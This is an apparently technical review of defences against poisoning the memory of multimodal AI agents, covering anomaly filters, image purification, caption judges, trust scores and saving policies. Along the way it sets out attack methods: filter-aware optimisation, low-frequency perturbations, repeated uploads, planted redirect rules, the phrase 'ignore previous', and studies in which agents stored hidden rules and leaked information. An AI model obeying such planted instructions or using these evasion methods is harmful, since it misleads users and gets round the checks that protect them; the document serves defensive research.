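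The exact figures are also open to doubt. Qian adapted the detectors while proposing a competing defence, CognitiveGuard, which reduced attack success to 8.3% with a 3.2% false positive rate and a delay of 6.5 seconds. The paper gives no settings for any of the six rivals and lists the adaptation of the three backdoor detectors as a limitation. Its text puts attack success under those three at 64% to 75%, but the lowest figure in its table is 69.2%. MagNet might have performed better if someone with a stake in it had tuned it, but Fares and colleagues' independent results for MagNet were also poor on several models.

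### Unusual is not the same as malicious

A distance filter can give legitimate images high anomaly scores. If a user has sent the dietary assistant only photos of meals for a year, their first holiday photo will be far from every stored image and score very high. The same could happen with the first scan of a doctor's letter, or after the user buys a phone whose camera produces different colours. These images may be among the most useful to remember because they contain something the agent does not already know.

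The defender could widen the reference set to include other people's holiday pictures. This reduces false alarms but also makes it easier for a poisoned picture to pass the filter.

An optimised picture can look normal to the filter. The altered dog photo at (0.96, 0.28) lies close to the real lunch photo at (0.8, 0.6), so a filter trained on lunches would probably accept it. Qian's attack similarly optimises a picture so that its embedding moves towards a target such as home office furniture, which is common in a shopping agent's memory. Qian says this is why the detectors fail.

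The dog photo is odd because its pixels and embedding don't match. The embedding alone can't reveal this mismatch, but a second encoder might. Qian found that the attack carried over less well to DINOv2, which was trained very differently from the encoders the attacker had prepared for, and reports a gap of 30%. In exploratory runs, requiring CLIP and DINOv2 to agree at retrieval lowered attack success but also made the recommendations worse.

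Another option is to measure closeness to likely questions instead of distance from normal pictures. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, does this for text-only memory. A poisoned entry has to resemble the victim's questions, or the search will not retrieve it. MEMSAD therefore compares each candidate *c* with a history *H* of past questions and takes the highest similarity:

$$s(c) = \max_{q \in H} \cos\big(E(c), E(q)\big)$$

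The filter flags a candidate entry if its highest similarity to any past question exceeds the average for harmless entries by more than *κ* standard deviations. If harmless entries average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and *κ* is 2, the threshold is 0.60. Gowda's deployed version averages the candidate's highest similarity with its mean similarity to all past questions, to catch entries that target many questions at once.

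The method is appealing because evading it should make a poisoned entry harder to retrieve. Gowda proves that any small, continuous change to the embedding that lowers the highest-similarity score also lowers the entry's similarity to the question it targets. For the deployed version, the link is weaker and needs an extra assumption. The proof also doesn't cover word substitutions, which are not continuous, and replacing some words with synonyms let poisoned entries evade detection with almost no loss of retrieval.

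Pixel values allow much finer adjustments than words, so the idea may suit images better, but Gowda did not test it on images. Even then, the filter could flag useful pictures, because a genuine lunch photo also lies close to questions about lunch. The attacker's image also only has to rank in the top *k*, and an ordinary score may be enough for that if the store has few good matches.

### Attackers who know the filter

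Most of the detection rates above come from attackers who ignored the filter. An adaptive attacker includes it in the optimisation. In simplified form, the attacker looks for a disturbance *δ* that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; L_{\text{attack}}(x+\delta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{detect}}(x+\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The first term is small when the picture misleads the agent, the second is small when the filter's score looks normal, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The limit *ε* keeps the change hard to see. If a picture misleads the agent and also gets a normal score, the filter fails on it, even if it performed well against other attacks.

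In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten proposed detectors of adversarial inputs to image classifiers and defeated them all with attacks designed around the detectors' tests. Many of these detectors had looked effective against standard attacks.

Florian Tramèr later gave a more general reason for caution in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022). Suppose a detector reliably flags any misclassified picture that an attacker can make with changes up to size *ε*. Someone could then use it to build a classifier that resists changes up to half that size. Given an altered picture, the classifier searches everything within *ε*/2 of it for a version the detector accepts, and returns that version's label. Such a version exists because the clean original is within range. Any accepted version is within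 *ε* of the original, so by assumption its label is correct.

The search would take far too much computing to be practical. But researchers have spent years trying to build classifiers that resist such changes, with limited success, so a claim of near-perfect detection implies a breakthrough on that problem too. The argument concerns worst-case attacks on classifiers. A filter may still be useful against a careless attacker, and some attackers of an agent's memory may be unable to find the worst case.

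Recent results for vision-language models fit this history. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report the chance that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 50%. Against three attacks that ignored the detector, their method averaged about 99% on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another standard picture set. In a separate experiment with attacks that took each detector into account, it averaged 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10. Mahalanobis distance scored 69.3% and 73.2%, and three other embedding scores fell between 65% and 75%. At that level, a threshold low enough to catch most attacks would also flag a large share of clean pictures.

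MirrorCheck can choose its image generator and encoders at random for each picture and add a little noise to the encoders' internal values, so that an attacker has no fixed target. Fares and colleagues attacked it with full knowledge of the system, averaging over the random choices. Detection accuracy was close to 95% with three encoders at the lower noise levels, and above 98% with seven or more encoders at every noise level.

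This test used only ten pairs of images and targets. With seven encoders, the filter was about 91% accurate against one ordinary attack on the same captioning model, which is lower than its accuracy against the adaptive attack. An attacker who knows about the filter should not be easier to catch than one who ignores it, so the adaptive attack may have been weak, or ten pairs may have been too few to tell.

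An attacker can also leave less evidence by changing the picture less. *FeatureLens* (2025) reports this effect for images designed to make a vision-language model ignore its safety rules. Detection accuracy fell from 98.2% when the attacker could change pixels without limit to 86.8% when no colour value could change by more than 16/255. Qian's main attack uses half that limit, so its pictures may be even harder to detect.

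## Cleaning an image before it is stored

Purification alters every incoming picture enough to disrupt a hidden perturbation, so it doesn't need to identify which pictures are poisoned. Filters do, and Qian's six detectors missed most poisoned pictures because they looked ordinary. Purification rejects nothing, so it has no false positives in the usual sense, but it removes some detail from every harmless picture, whereas a filter leaves the pictures it accepts unchanged.

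The defender still has to alter the pictures enough to remove the disturbance, but not so much that the agent can no longer read text in them, such as a menu in a photo.

### Blur and JPEG compression

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A neighbour at a distance of *d* pixels gets a weight proportional to

$$w(d) = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2r^2}\right)$$

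where the radius *r* sets how far the averaging reaches. Suppose a row of pixels all have the value 100, and an attacker alternately adds and subtracts 8, giving 108, 92, 108, 92. A plain average over three neighbours gives 102.7 or 97.3, so the disturbance shrinks from 8 to 2.7. A wider average shrinks it further. But if the attacker adds 8 to a whole patch of the picture, the average in the middle of the patch is still 108. Blur therefore works against fine speckle and does little against broad, gradual changes, which researchers call low-frequency.

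JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is larger at lower quality settings. With a step of 20, a strength of 43 becomes 40. If a disturbance raises the strength to 48, the result is still 40, so rounding removes the disturbance. If it raises the strength to 51, the result is 60, so compression increases the change from 8 to 20.

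An attacker can prepare a disturbance that survives JPEG compression. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, using questions about text in photos and an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. With JPEG at quality 20, the agent scored 70.6% on attacked photos when the attacker had prepared for qualities of 60 to 95, and 58.5% when the attacker had also prepared for qualities down to 10. They also cite an earlier study, PRAC, in which JPEG at quality 75 cut an attack's success from 93.3% to 21.6%. Success rose to 53.3% when the attacker accounted for the compression while optimising the picture.

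### Five defences against Lucid

Bouzidi and colleagues tested blur (radius 4) and JPEG compression (quality 25) on stored pictures, along with three checks that work on captions or search results. After blurring or compression, a model captioned the cleaned picture again. The tests used the uncontradicted case, in which the altered picture introduces a new topic, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. The table shows how often the agent's answer contained the false claim.

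| Defence | AUGUSTUS | MuRAG | NGMemory | UniversalRAG | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 31.2% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 35.9% |
| Blur | 18.8% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| JPEG | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Caption judge | 31.2% | 31.2% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 35.9% |
| Semantic-drift filter | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 18.8% | 32.8% |
| Retrieval anomaly score | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% |

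The rates suggest 16 pictures per system, as in the earlier Lucid results. If each system answered 16 questions, the attack changed 23 of 64 answers with no defence, 10 with blur and 12 with JPEG. Both methods helped in all four systems, so the improvement is probably real, but a difference of two answers is too small to rank blur above JPEG.

Cleaning did not stop the systems from retrieving the poisoned entries, which they did for 60 of 64 questions with blur and 59 without any defence. The entries still reached the model but misled it less often. Some of that improvement may come from the new captions alone, because the undefended runs appear to have used captions supplied as part of the attack. Re-captioning the altered picture without cleaning it would separate the two effects, but the comparison does not include such a run.

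The caption judge, a language model that reads each caption before the system saves it, made no difference. The captions were fluent and plausible, and the judge had no record of the real picture to compare them with.

The semantic-drift filter uses TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives rarer words more weight, and blocks captions that score below 0.20. It helped only in UniversalRAG. In AUGUSTUS and MuRAG, attack success rose by the equivalent of one answer, which is probably noise.

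The retrieval anomaly score drops any retrieved entry whose similarity is below 0.10. Lucid's entries closely match the questions they target, so this threshold catches few of them. In NGMemory it also lowered the F1 score, which measures how much the agent's ordinary answers overlap with the correct ones, from 0.545 to 0.453.

The paper's text does not match its table in several places. According to the text, the anomaly score left attack success unchanged at 31.2%, but in the table attack success fell for NGMemory and UniversalRAG. The text also describes the graph-based systems as unaffected by the drift filter, although NGMemory's retrieval rate fell from 100% to 68.8%. The reported 17 blocked captions out of 20 do not fit a test with 16 pictures. UniversalRAG still retrieved the poisoned entry for 18.8% of questions, or 3 in 16, which would mean the filter blocked 13.

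Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that defences must act on the image before captioning, but in an appendix they recommend acting at recall instead of at storage. The measured results support acting before captioning. Bouzidi and colleagues also warn that blur and JPEG may fail against newer, stealthier attacks, and Lucid was not designed to survive either.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to turn noisy pictures back into clean ones. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes how DiffPure, the standard purifier of this type, uses such a model. It first adds a limited amount of random noise to the picture:

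$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here *x*₀ is the uploaded picture and *ε* is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number *ᾱ*ₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level *t* rises, so the picture fades and the noise grows.

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1. On that scale, a change of 8/255 is about 0.06. If *ᾱ*ₜ is 0.96, the formula multiplies the picture by 0.98 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, more than three times the size of the attacker's change. The noise hides that change at any single pixel, but a person would still recognise the dog in the photo.

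The diffusion model then removes the noise over several steps. Because it has learnt from ordinary pictures, it fills in what such pictures usually contain and, ideally, leaves out the disturbance. The system stores this reconstruction.

More noise hides the disturbance better but leaves the model less of the picture to work from. *DiffAttack* (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures used to test several of the fast filters. Accuracy on clean pictures fell as the noise increased, but low noise left the purifier vulnerable to attack. A moderate amount of noise gave the best accuracy on attacked pictures.

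Lin and colleagues compared diffusion with simpler methods at settings that do about the same harm to clean pictures. In their test, which did not involve memory, an agent viewed a shopping page with five products and picked the one the user had asked for. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product, making visible changes of up to 64/255 that were designed to survive resizing and compression. Under attack, the agent's accuracy was 85.0% with a four-step diffusion purifier called DC-4, and at most 40.0% with JPEG, reduced colour depth or simple added noise. DC-4 lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3 percentage points and took about one second to clean a page once on a data-centre graphics processor.

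### How CognitiveGuard decides when to stop

CognitiveGuard, Qian's defence, purifies every picture at upload and, in a second stage, checks memories at recall. It purifies pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, using ten denoising steps by default.

If a purifier decides how much to clean by keeping the cleaned picture's embedding close to the uploaded picture's, it protects the poison along with the harmless content. In the earlier example, an attacker moved a dog photo's embedding from (0, 1) to (0.96, 0.28). This purifier would keep the embedding near (0.96, 0.28), where the attacker wanted it.

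Qian's rule therefore compares the cleaned picture with known harmless ones. It chooses the smallest amount of cleaning *t* that meets two conditions:

$$t^* = \min\left\{t : \|E(\hat{x}^{(t)}) - \mu_{\text{ben}}\| < \tau_{\text{ref}} \ \text{ and } \ \sigma^{(t)} < \sigma_{\text{thr}}\right\}$$

The first condition requires the embedding of the cleaned picture to lie within a distance *τ*ref of *μ*ben, the centroid of harmless pictures in the user's memory. The second requires the variance *σ* of the embeddings to be small when the system cleans the picture several times, using different random noise each time.

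Whether this works depends on what the user normally stores. If most of the user's pictures show dogs, the centroid might be (0, 1), which is 1.2 away from the poisoned photo, so cleaning continues. If the user mostly stores pictures of lunches, with a centroid at (0.8, 0.6), the poisoned photo is only 0.36 away, while the genuine dog photo is 0.89 away. With a threshold of 0.5, the first condition would accept the poisoned photo at once and keep cleaning the genuine one. An attacker could therefore benefit from the rule by aiming at content that is common in the user's memory.

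Because a new user has too few pictures to form a centroid, CognitiveGuard uses reference pictures of the same category from public datasets, which Qian acknowledges may work less well. An attacker can also guess public references more easily than the contents of a private photo collection.

Some of the reference pictures may be poisoned. If a fraction *f* of them is, the centroid moves a fraction *f* of the way from the harmless pictures towards the poisoned ones. Qian takes the references from the "90th percentile" by upload age, which appears to mean the oldest tenth. For a user with 50 pictures, that would be five, and one poisoned picture among them would move the centroid a fifth of the way towards it. Using old pictures keeps a recent attacker out of the reference set, but a poisoned picture that stays in memory eventually becomes old enough to join it. None of the adaptive attacks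 Qian describes poisons the references.

With purification alone, the share of attacks that changed the recommendation through the poisoned memory fell from 82.3% to 45.2%. Purification took 0.3 seconds per picture and prevented 45% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 24% for the best of Qian's six filters. A stricter setting with about 15 steps took 0.45 seconds, 50% longer, but reduced the share of successful attacks by only another 3.4 percentage points, to 41.8%.

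These figures do not show whether the stopping rule helps. Qian reports 45.2% for both DiffPure and CognitiveGuard's first stage alone, as if the two were the same. Qian lists an "embedding stability threshold" among the settings but gives no values for the two thresholds in the formula, so it is unclear which rule the experiments used.

One test casts some doubt on choosing the amount of cleaning separately for each picture. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) proposes SSNI, which estimates a noise level for each picture. When Lin and colleagues tested it on their shopping pages, the agent was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level that did the same harm to clean pages. SSNI added too little noise because its estimator did not distinguish the attacker's broad colour changes from normal content.

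Lin and colleagues also tested DiffCAP, which, like CognitiveGuard, uses image embeddings to decide when to stop. Five versions of its rule gave accuracies of 28.3% to 35.0% on the same pages. The defences differed less on photos containing text when changes were limited to 8/255, Qian's main setting. Accuracy was then 87.6% with DC-4, 84.7% with SSNI and 60.6% with DiffCAP, compared with 22.8% without a defence. These results are only indirect evidence about Qian's rule, which differs from DiffCAP's, but they show that an embedding-based rule can stop too early.

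### The dispute over purification's robustness

According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's developers originally reported that an image classifier protected by DiffPure correctly identified 70.64% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Later researchers questioned whether the attacks behind such figures were strong enough.

An attacker builds an effective disturbance by calculating gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the final result. A purifier makes this harder because the calculation has to run back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of computer memory, and because its random noise changes the result from one run to the next. Early tests approximated the gradients, and *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a different diffusion purifier, found that adaptive tests of DiffPure "remained insufficient". Later attacks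 calculated the gradients through all the denoising steps, one segment at a time.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that a gradient-based attack can steer the diffusion model used for purification so that its "cleaned" output is what the attacker wants. This challenges the usual explanation of why purification works, which is that the diffusion model pulls an altered picture back towards natural ones. They attribute the earlier favourable results to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purified each attacked picture only once.

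The second criticism matters because purification is random. Suppose a poisoned picture survives cleaning 10% of the time. A single test would probably show the defence succeeding, but an attacker who uploads the picture ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one working copy stored (1 − 0.9¹⁰). *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about resubmission. According to *DiffBreak*, purification "collapses" once tests account for randomness and repeated attempts. Repeated attempts are especially useful against persistent memory, because the attacker needs only one successful write and the stored copy then remains unchanged.

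DiffBreak also introduced an attack that uses low-frequency changes. *TARO* (2026) tested this attack on CIFAR-10, and two standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0.0% accuracy. A denoiser is unlikely to remove a gradual colour shift because it looks more like lighting than noise. TARO's own purifier did substantially better, but that test covered only 64 pictures, repeated three times.

Researchers also disagree about why purification works. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of the protection to randomness, which makes it hard for an attacker to find a direction that works, and argues that the purifiers do not really remove disturbances. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purification rarely restores the original picture and mostly smooths the disturbance. Measurements by Lin and colleagues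 fit this view. After DC-4 had cleaned the shopping pages, the attacked photo still held a median of 91% of the energy of low-frequency disturbances, although the agent usually chose the right product. If the protection comes mainly from randomness, an attacker who can average over many random runs can get around it.

Diffusion is harder to attack than blur or JPEG. As *Shared Vulnerabilities* explains, blur and JPEG change a picture so little that an attacker can calculate gradients as if the defence were not there. A diffusion purifier changes even clean pictures too much for that shortcut. Attacking it also takes a lot of computing. *Keep It Real* (2025) reduced a weakened nine-step purifier to an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1%, starting from 64 correctly classified pictures. That attack ran for two days on two data-centre graphics processors. Another attempt took about 2,000 processor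 hours.

Lin and colleagues ran the test closest to an agent's normal use. Their informed attacker knows the purifier and optimises the product photo through it for a specific page. The table shows how often the agent still chose the right product on 60 attacked pages.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Attacker does not know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
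| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The informed attacker lowers DC-4's accuracy by 30 points, but DC-4 is still almost 50 points more accurate than JPEG. Adding more noise recovers most of the loss but lowers accuracy on clean pages by another 2.3 points. Lin and colleagues treat the figures in the last column as upper limits, since a stronger attack could lower them.

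There is less evidence on how well purification protects stored images against attackers who plan for it. An attack designed around the purifier raised the success rate against all of CognitiveGuard from 8.3% to 14.7%, but Qian gives no equivalent figure for purification alone. The drop to 45.2% therefore applies to attackers who did not plan for purification. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* found no published adaptive attack on CoDefend, a purifier for models that take images and text. Given what happened to DiffPure, this may only mean that nobody has tried one.

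### What cleaning leaves in and what it destroys

Clearly printed commands and false labels survive purification. Stronger cleaning would not help, because anything strong enough to make a false label unreadable would do the same to every genuine label. Noise might erase text as faint as MemVenom's, but the diffusion model might also restore it as part of the page.

Cleaning does the clearest damage to small print. Many purifiers shrink each picture to 256 by 256 pixels, the input size of their diffusion model. When Lin and colleagues did this to photos containing text, the agent's accuracy on questions about them fell by 35.7 points with one model and 58.8 points with another, even with no attack. Cleaning the picture at full size, in overlapping tiles, reduced the drop for the first model to 4.0 points.

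That lower figure depends on cleaning each photo 20 times and taking the agent's most common answer. Averaged over individual cleaned copies, the loss was 10.8 points. A memory system that stores a single cleaned copy would probably have a loss closer to 10.8 points. It could store several copies and compare the answers at recall, but that would use more space and more model calls.

Leaving the text uncleaned would not solve the problem either, because an attacker would change the same pixels that the agent needs. When Lin and colleagues let an attacker change only the strokes of the letters, the attack succeeded on 64% of 50 photos, compared with 5% of 21 photos for the same attack on a non-text area of equal size. Cleaning only the tiles with text reduced accuracy about as much as cleaning the whole picture, while cleaning only the other tiles barely reduced it.

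Cleaning an image may also remove or alter details that were never written down. *DMV-Bench* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a shopping agent can remember small objects that appear only in product photos. After several sessions, the user asks to go back to "the product with the teal sleep mask", though no title or description mentions the mask. If a purifier had smoothed the mask away or changed its colour, the agent would have no other record of it.

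Medical images could be damaged in the same way. A diffusion model trained on everyday pictures might smooth over a small mark on a scan or redraw a blurred digit in a dose as a different one. A wrong digit would be worse than a blurred one because it would look sharp, and the agent would have no reason to doubt it. A system could keep the original outside the searchable store for a person to check, provided the agent never loads that copy as a memory.

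## Slower checks before writing: model judges and evidence rules

Purification leaves printed commands and false labels readable, so a slower check has to examine the picture's content before the system stores anything. Some of these checks test whether the content looks safe, and others test whether the agent has enough evidence to believe it. A command to copy every email to a stranger looks unsafe whoever sent it, but "This snack bar contains no peanuts" looks harmless and is dangerous only if false, so the agent needs evidence to judge it.

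### What a caption judge lacks

The caption judge that Bouzidi and colleagues tested stopped none of Lucid's attacks. In one example, the agent mistook pesto pasta for fruit. The judge receives a caption such as "a bowl of fresh fruit", which would describe a genuine photo of fruit equally well, so even a stronger model would have to accept both or reject both.

A judge given the picture can compare the caption with it. But an alteration that misled the captioning model may also mislead the judge, especially if both use the same encoder. A second captioning model with a different encoder is a better safeguard. If one model describes fruit and the other pasta, the system can hold the item back without determining which is right. This requires an extra model call per picture, and the comparison has to allow harmless differences, such as "stew" and "curry".

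Neither addition helps when the photo is unaltered but the label in it is false. To detect this, the judge needs evidence from outside the picture, such as the manufacturer's ingredient list.

General safety filters have a similar weakness. On ShopBench-Agent, Qian tested an input filter and an output moderator that ran when the user made a request, not at upload. The input filter reduced the share of attacks that succeeded through the poisoned memory from 82.3% to 71.5%, and the output moderator reduced it to 78.9%. Qian attributes these results to the pictures influencing the agent through their meaning and containing nothing explicitly malicious. Zhang and colleagues adapted a guardrail and a safety classifier to defend against MemVenom and judged both insufficient. Such tools check for direct attempts to break the rules, but MemVenom's malicious content reaches the agent as a recalled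 memory.

### Trust scores

A composite trust score combines several tests into one number, and the system stores an item only if that number is high enough. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, built one for an agent that answers hospital staff's questions from health records. All staff share one memory, and the attacker is an ordinary user who tries to plant a rule in it that redirects one patient's ID to another's, so that a later question returns the wrong patient's records. The agent handles only text, but the same method could score captions.

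The first tests run before the agent answers. A program looks for suspicious characters and for phrases such as "Knowledge:" and "ignore previous", and a language model can classify messages that remain unclear. The agent skips any message that looks high-risk.

After the agent answers, the program inspects the code the agent wrote to query the database, and a model can rate that code's relevance to the question. Each failed test subtracts a fixed penalty from the score. Another layer compares the answer with the correct one in the dataset, can rerun the code in isolation, and searches for redirections such as "use patient Y instead".

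Sunil and colleagues sent 101 poisoned queries to the agent in each of two runs, using the same model as agent and guard.

| Model | Candidate memories | Stored | Stored and poisoned | Scores of stored entries | Scores of rejected entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 to 0.40 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 151 | 82 | 54 | all 1.0 | 0.28 to 0.40 |

With GPT-4o-mini, nothing entered memory, whether poisoned or not. A rule that rejects everything would block poison equally well, and *MemPoison* (2026), a study of attacks on text memory, includes such a rule, RejectAll, as a control. The run also provides little evidence about how well the score itself works. Only two of the 101 poisoned queries appear among the rejections, and Sunil and colleagues think the earlier moderation stage probably stopped many of the others.

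With Gemini-2.0-Flash, 54 of the 82 stored entries were poisoned. Adjusting the threshold could not have separated them from the 28 harmless ones, because every stored entry scored 1.0. Every rejected entry scored 0.40 or less, so any threshold between those values gives the same result.

The attack was designed to pass such tests. Each poisoned query also asked for a real clinical calculation, so the code could be safe and the answer correct despite the false redirection that accompanied them. All 54 entries contained "Knowledge:", which is on the list of suspicious phrases, so the keyword test should have helped, but it evidently did not decide the outcome. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the defence worked as a "confidence filter", not a "security filter". They suggest checking each redirection against a protected database, which would test the claim itself. A deployed agent would need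 such a source anyway, because it has no dataset of correct answers.

### Saving policies

A saving policy defines what the judge must score and how the scores lead to a decision. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) proposes three such policies for agents that handle email and calendars. In the paper's tests, which used no pictures, five kinds of agent without a defence stored about 98% of the researchers' malicious messages, and the planted memories changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time.

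In the loosest policy, a language model gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the memory might be useful later. The middle policy has the model score four properties from 0 to 1: how identifiable the origin is (*o*), how reliable the information seems (*r*), how much the memory resembles an instruction (*t*), and how useful it would be (*u*). Ordinary code then calculates usefulness *U* and vulnerability *V*:

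$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1-o)$$

The system stores the memory if *U* is above 0.4 and *V* is below 0.6. The guidance to the judge sets the origin score at 1.0 for a user's own statement, 0.5 for a client's email and 0.2 for an untrusted email. It sets the type score at 1.0 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The table applies these scores to four invented cases, all of which look very useful.

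| Candidate memory | *o* | *r* | *t* | *u* | *U* | *V* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted email: "copy this address on project emails" | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | Reject |
| The same instruction in a client's email | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.50 | Store |
| Untrusted email: a colleague's "new" address | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.08 | Store |
| False fact in a photo the user uploaded | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | Store |

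The policy stops the obvious command but stores the false address, the example Torres and colleagues use to introduce their attack. Under the formula, contact information can never score above 0.1 for vulnerability, and a fact always scores 0, so only low usefulness could keep either out. But any memory that looks essential scores at least 0.6 for usefulness, even if the judge considers it completely unreliable. A real judge may depart from the guidance, but a false fact from a picture closely fits the policy's criteria for a safe memory.

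The strictest policy gives each memory seven scores. It immediately rejects a memory that scores below 0.6 for freedom from harm, a test that covers anything that could redirect messages, leak information or allow unauthorised actions. This should catch the false address, but it could equally reject a colleague's real change of address. The policy combines the other six scores into a weighted total and rejects memories that total less than 0.4. Sensitivity and source together carry 60% of the weight, while contradiction, instructions, verifiability and future use share the other 40%.

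Suppose the dietary assistant is about to store "the meal in the photo was a fruit bowl". The sentence reveals nothing sensitive, comes from the user's own upload, contradicts nothing and contains no command. It might score 0 on verifiability and 1 on everything else, for a total of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9, far above the threshold.

A second judge then looks for signs that hidden instructions have taken over the first. It works from the seven scores and the source metadata, so instructions in the suspicious message cannot reach it directly. This is a sensible precaution against such instructions, but it adds no evidence about what was on the plate.

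Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, combines the three policies with an optional screen at recall. They report that it greatly reduces the attack's success with little loss of usefulness. This result is for deceptive emails, and the arithmetic above suggests that it would not carry over to false pictures.

Other scores look similar but serve a different purpose. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines usefulness, confidence, novelty, recency and type of content into a weighted sum, with weights learnt from labelled memories. Confidence measures how closely a candidate memory's wording matches earlier turns of the conversation, which catches details that the model made up. But if a false caption is already part of the conversation, a memory copied from it matches perfectly, so using this score as a security check would favour the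 attacker's text.

### Reminders not to store outside rules

A reminder takes less computation than a separate judge because it only adds text to the agent's instructions. Huang and colleagues tested one against their quiz files containing a hidden rule about calendar invitations. They instructed the agent not to save rules from outside sources unless the user explicitly confirmed them. In later sessions, they used a second version that required the agent to get confirmation before disclosing information because of a stored rule. They placed the reminder both before and after the user's request.

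The table shows how often the agent wrote the rule to memory, averaged over three language models.

| Agent | Format | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Image | 65.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Code | PDF | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Code | Plain text | 96.7% | 84.4% |
| OpenClaw | Image | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenClaw | PDF | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenClaw | Plain text | 100.0% | 66.7% |

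For images and PDFs, the reminder stopped nearly every write, and the agents still answered the quiz questions about as well as before. The reminder was much less effective for plain text. As in the runs without a reminder, this may be because the agent opens images and PDFs with a separate tool and so trusts them less. The hidden rule was also in the first person ("please help me..."), so in plain text it would look like part of the user's request.

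Once the rule was in memory, the reminder had little effect. Claude Code leaked information in 96.7% of later sessions with or without the reminder, and OpenClaw's rate fell only from 97.8% to 96.7%. A stored rule no longer looks like outside content, which may be why the agent did not stop to ask. A developer who adds the reminder to an existing agent therefore also needs to search its memory for rules already there.

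These results come from the calendar scenario alone, and the attacker had not prepared for the reminder. An adaptive attacker could write that the user has already confirmed the rule. The reminder covers only rules, so it gives the agent no reason to question a false ingredient or street name.

### When a claim has earned belief

SAGE-Mem, described in *Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026), handles false facts more directly by separating evidence, which records what the agent has observed, from belief, which the agent can rely on later. One gate controls whether an observation may enter memory. Another promotes a claim from evidence to belief only if it has enough independent support and nothing conflicts with it. At recall, a memory's source also affects whether it may support an answer.

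Suppose the dietary assistant requires, say, two independent sources. An attacker posts a photo of a snack bar falsely labelled "peanut-free", and the agent sees the claim several times.

| New observation | Items supporting "peanut-free" | Independent sources | Conflict | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photo on a forum | 1 | 1 | No | Evidence |
| The same photo on a shop's page | 2 | 1 | No | Evidence |
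| The agent's own summary of the shop's page | 3 | 1 | No | Evidence |
| The manufacturer's list, which includes peanuts | 3 | 1 | Yes | Disputed evidence |

A rule that counted items would have promoted the false claim at the second row. Counting sources prevents this if the system traces all three items to one picture. It can match identical files easily and compare embeddings to find a cropped or recompressed copy. But if the attacker prints the label, photographs it from two angles and posts the photos from two accounts, they may look like independent evidence.

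Promptfoo's *Long-Term Memory Authority Laundering*, a security guide, describes three ways untrusted content can gain authority. The agent can summarise it in its own words, a trusted tool can repeat it, or an attacker can arrange for several sources to agree. Promptfoo recommends counting sources as independent only if they have different verified identities, belong to different organisations and draw on different original data. It also says repeated untrusted claims should not count, so even two unrelated forum posts would not support the snack bar's label. *MemShield*, a defence applied when memories are recalled, looks for signs of coordination, such as entries that share a writer or many entries added within a short time.

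The same rule also holds back true facts that come up only once. If the user mentions a peanut allergy in one message and never repeats it, the allergy has only one source, so it stays in evidence and doesn't become a belief. An assistant that relied only on beliefs might then recommend the snack bar, which would be a worse mistake than forgetting a favourite restaurant. The teal sleep mask from the shopping test would also fail the rule, because it appears in only one product photo.

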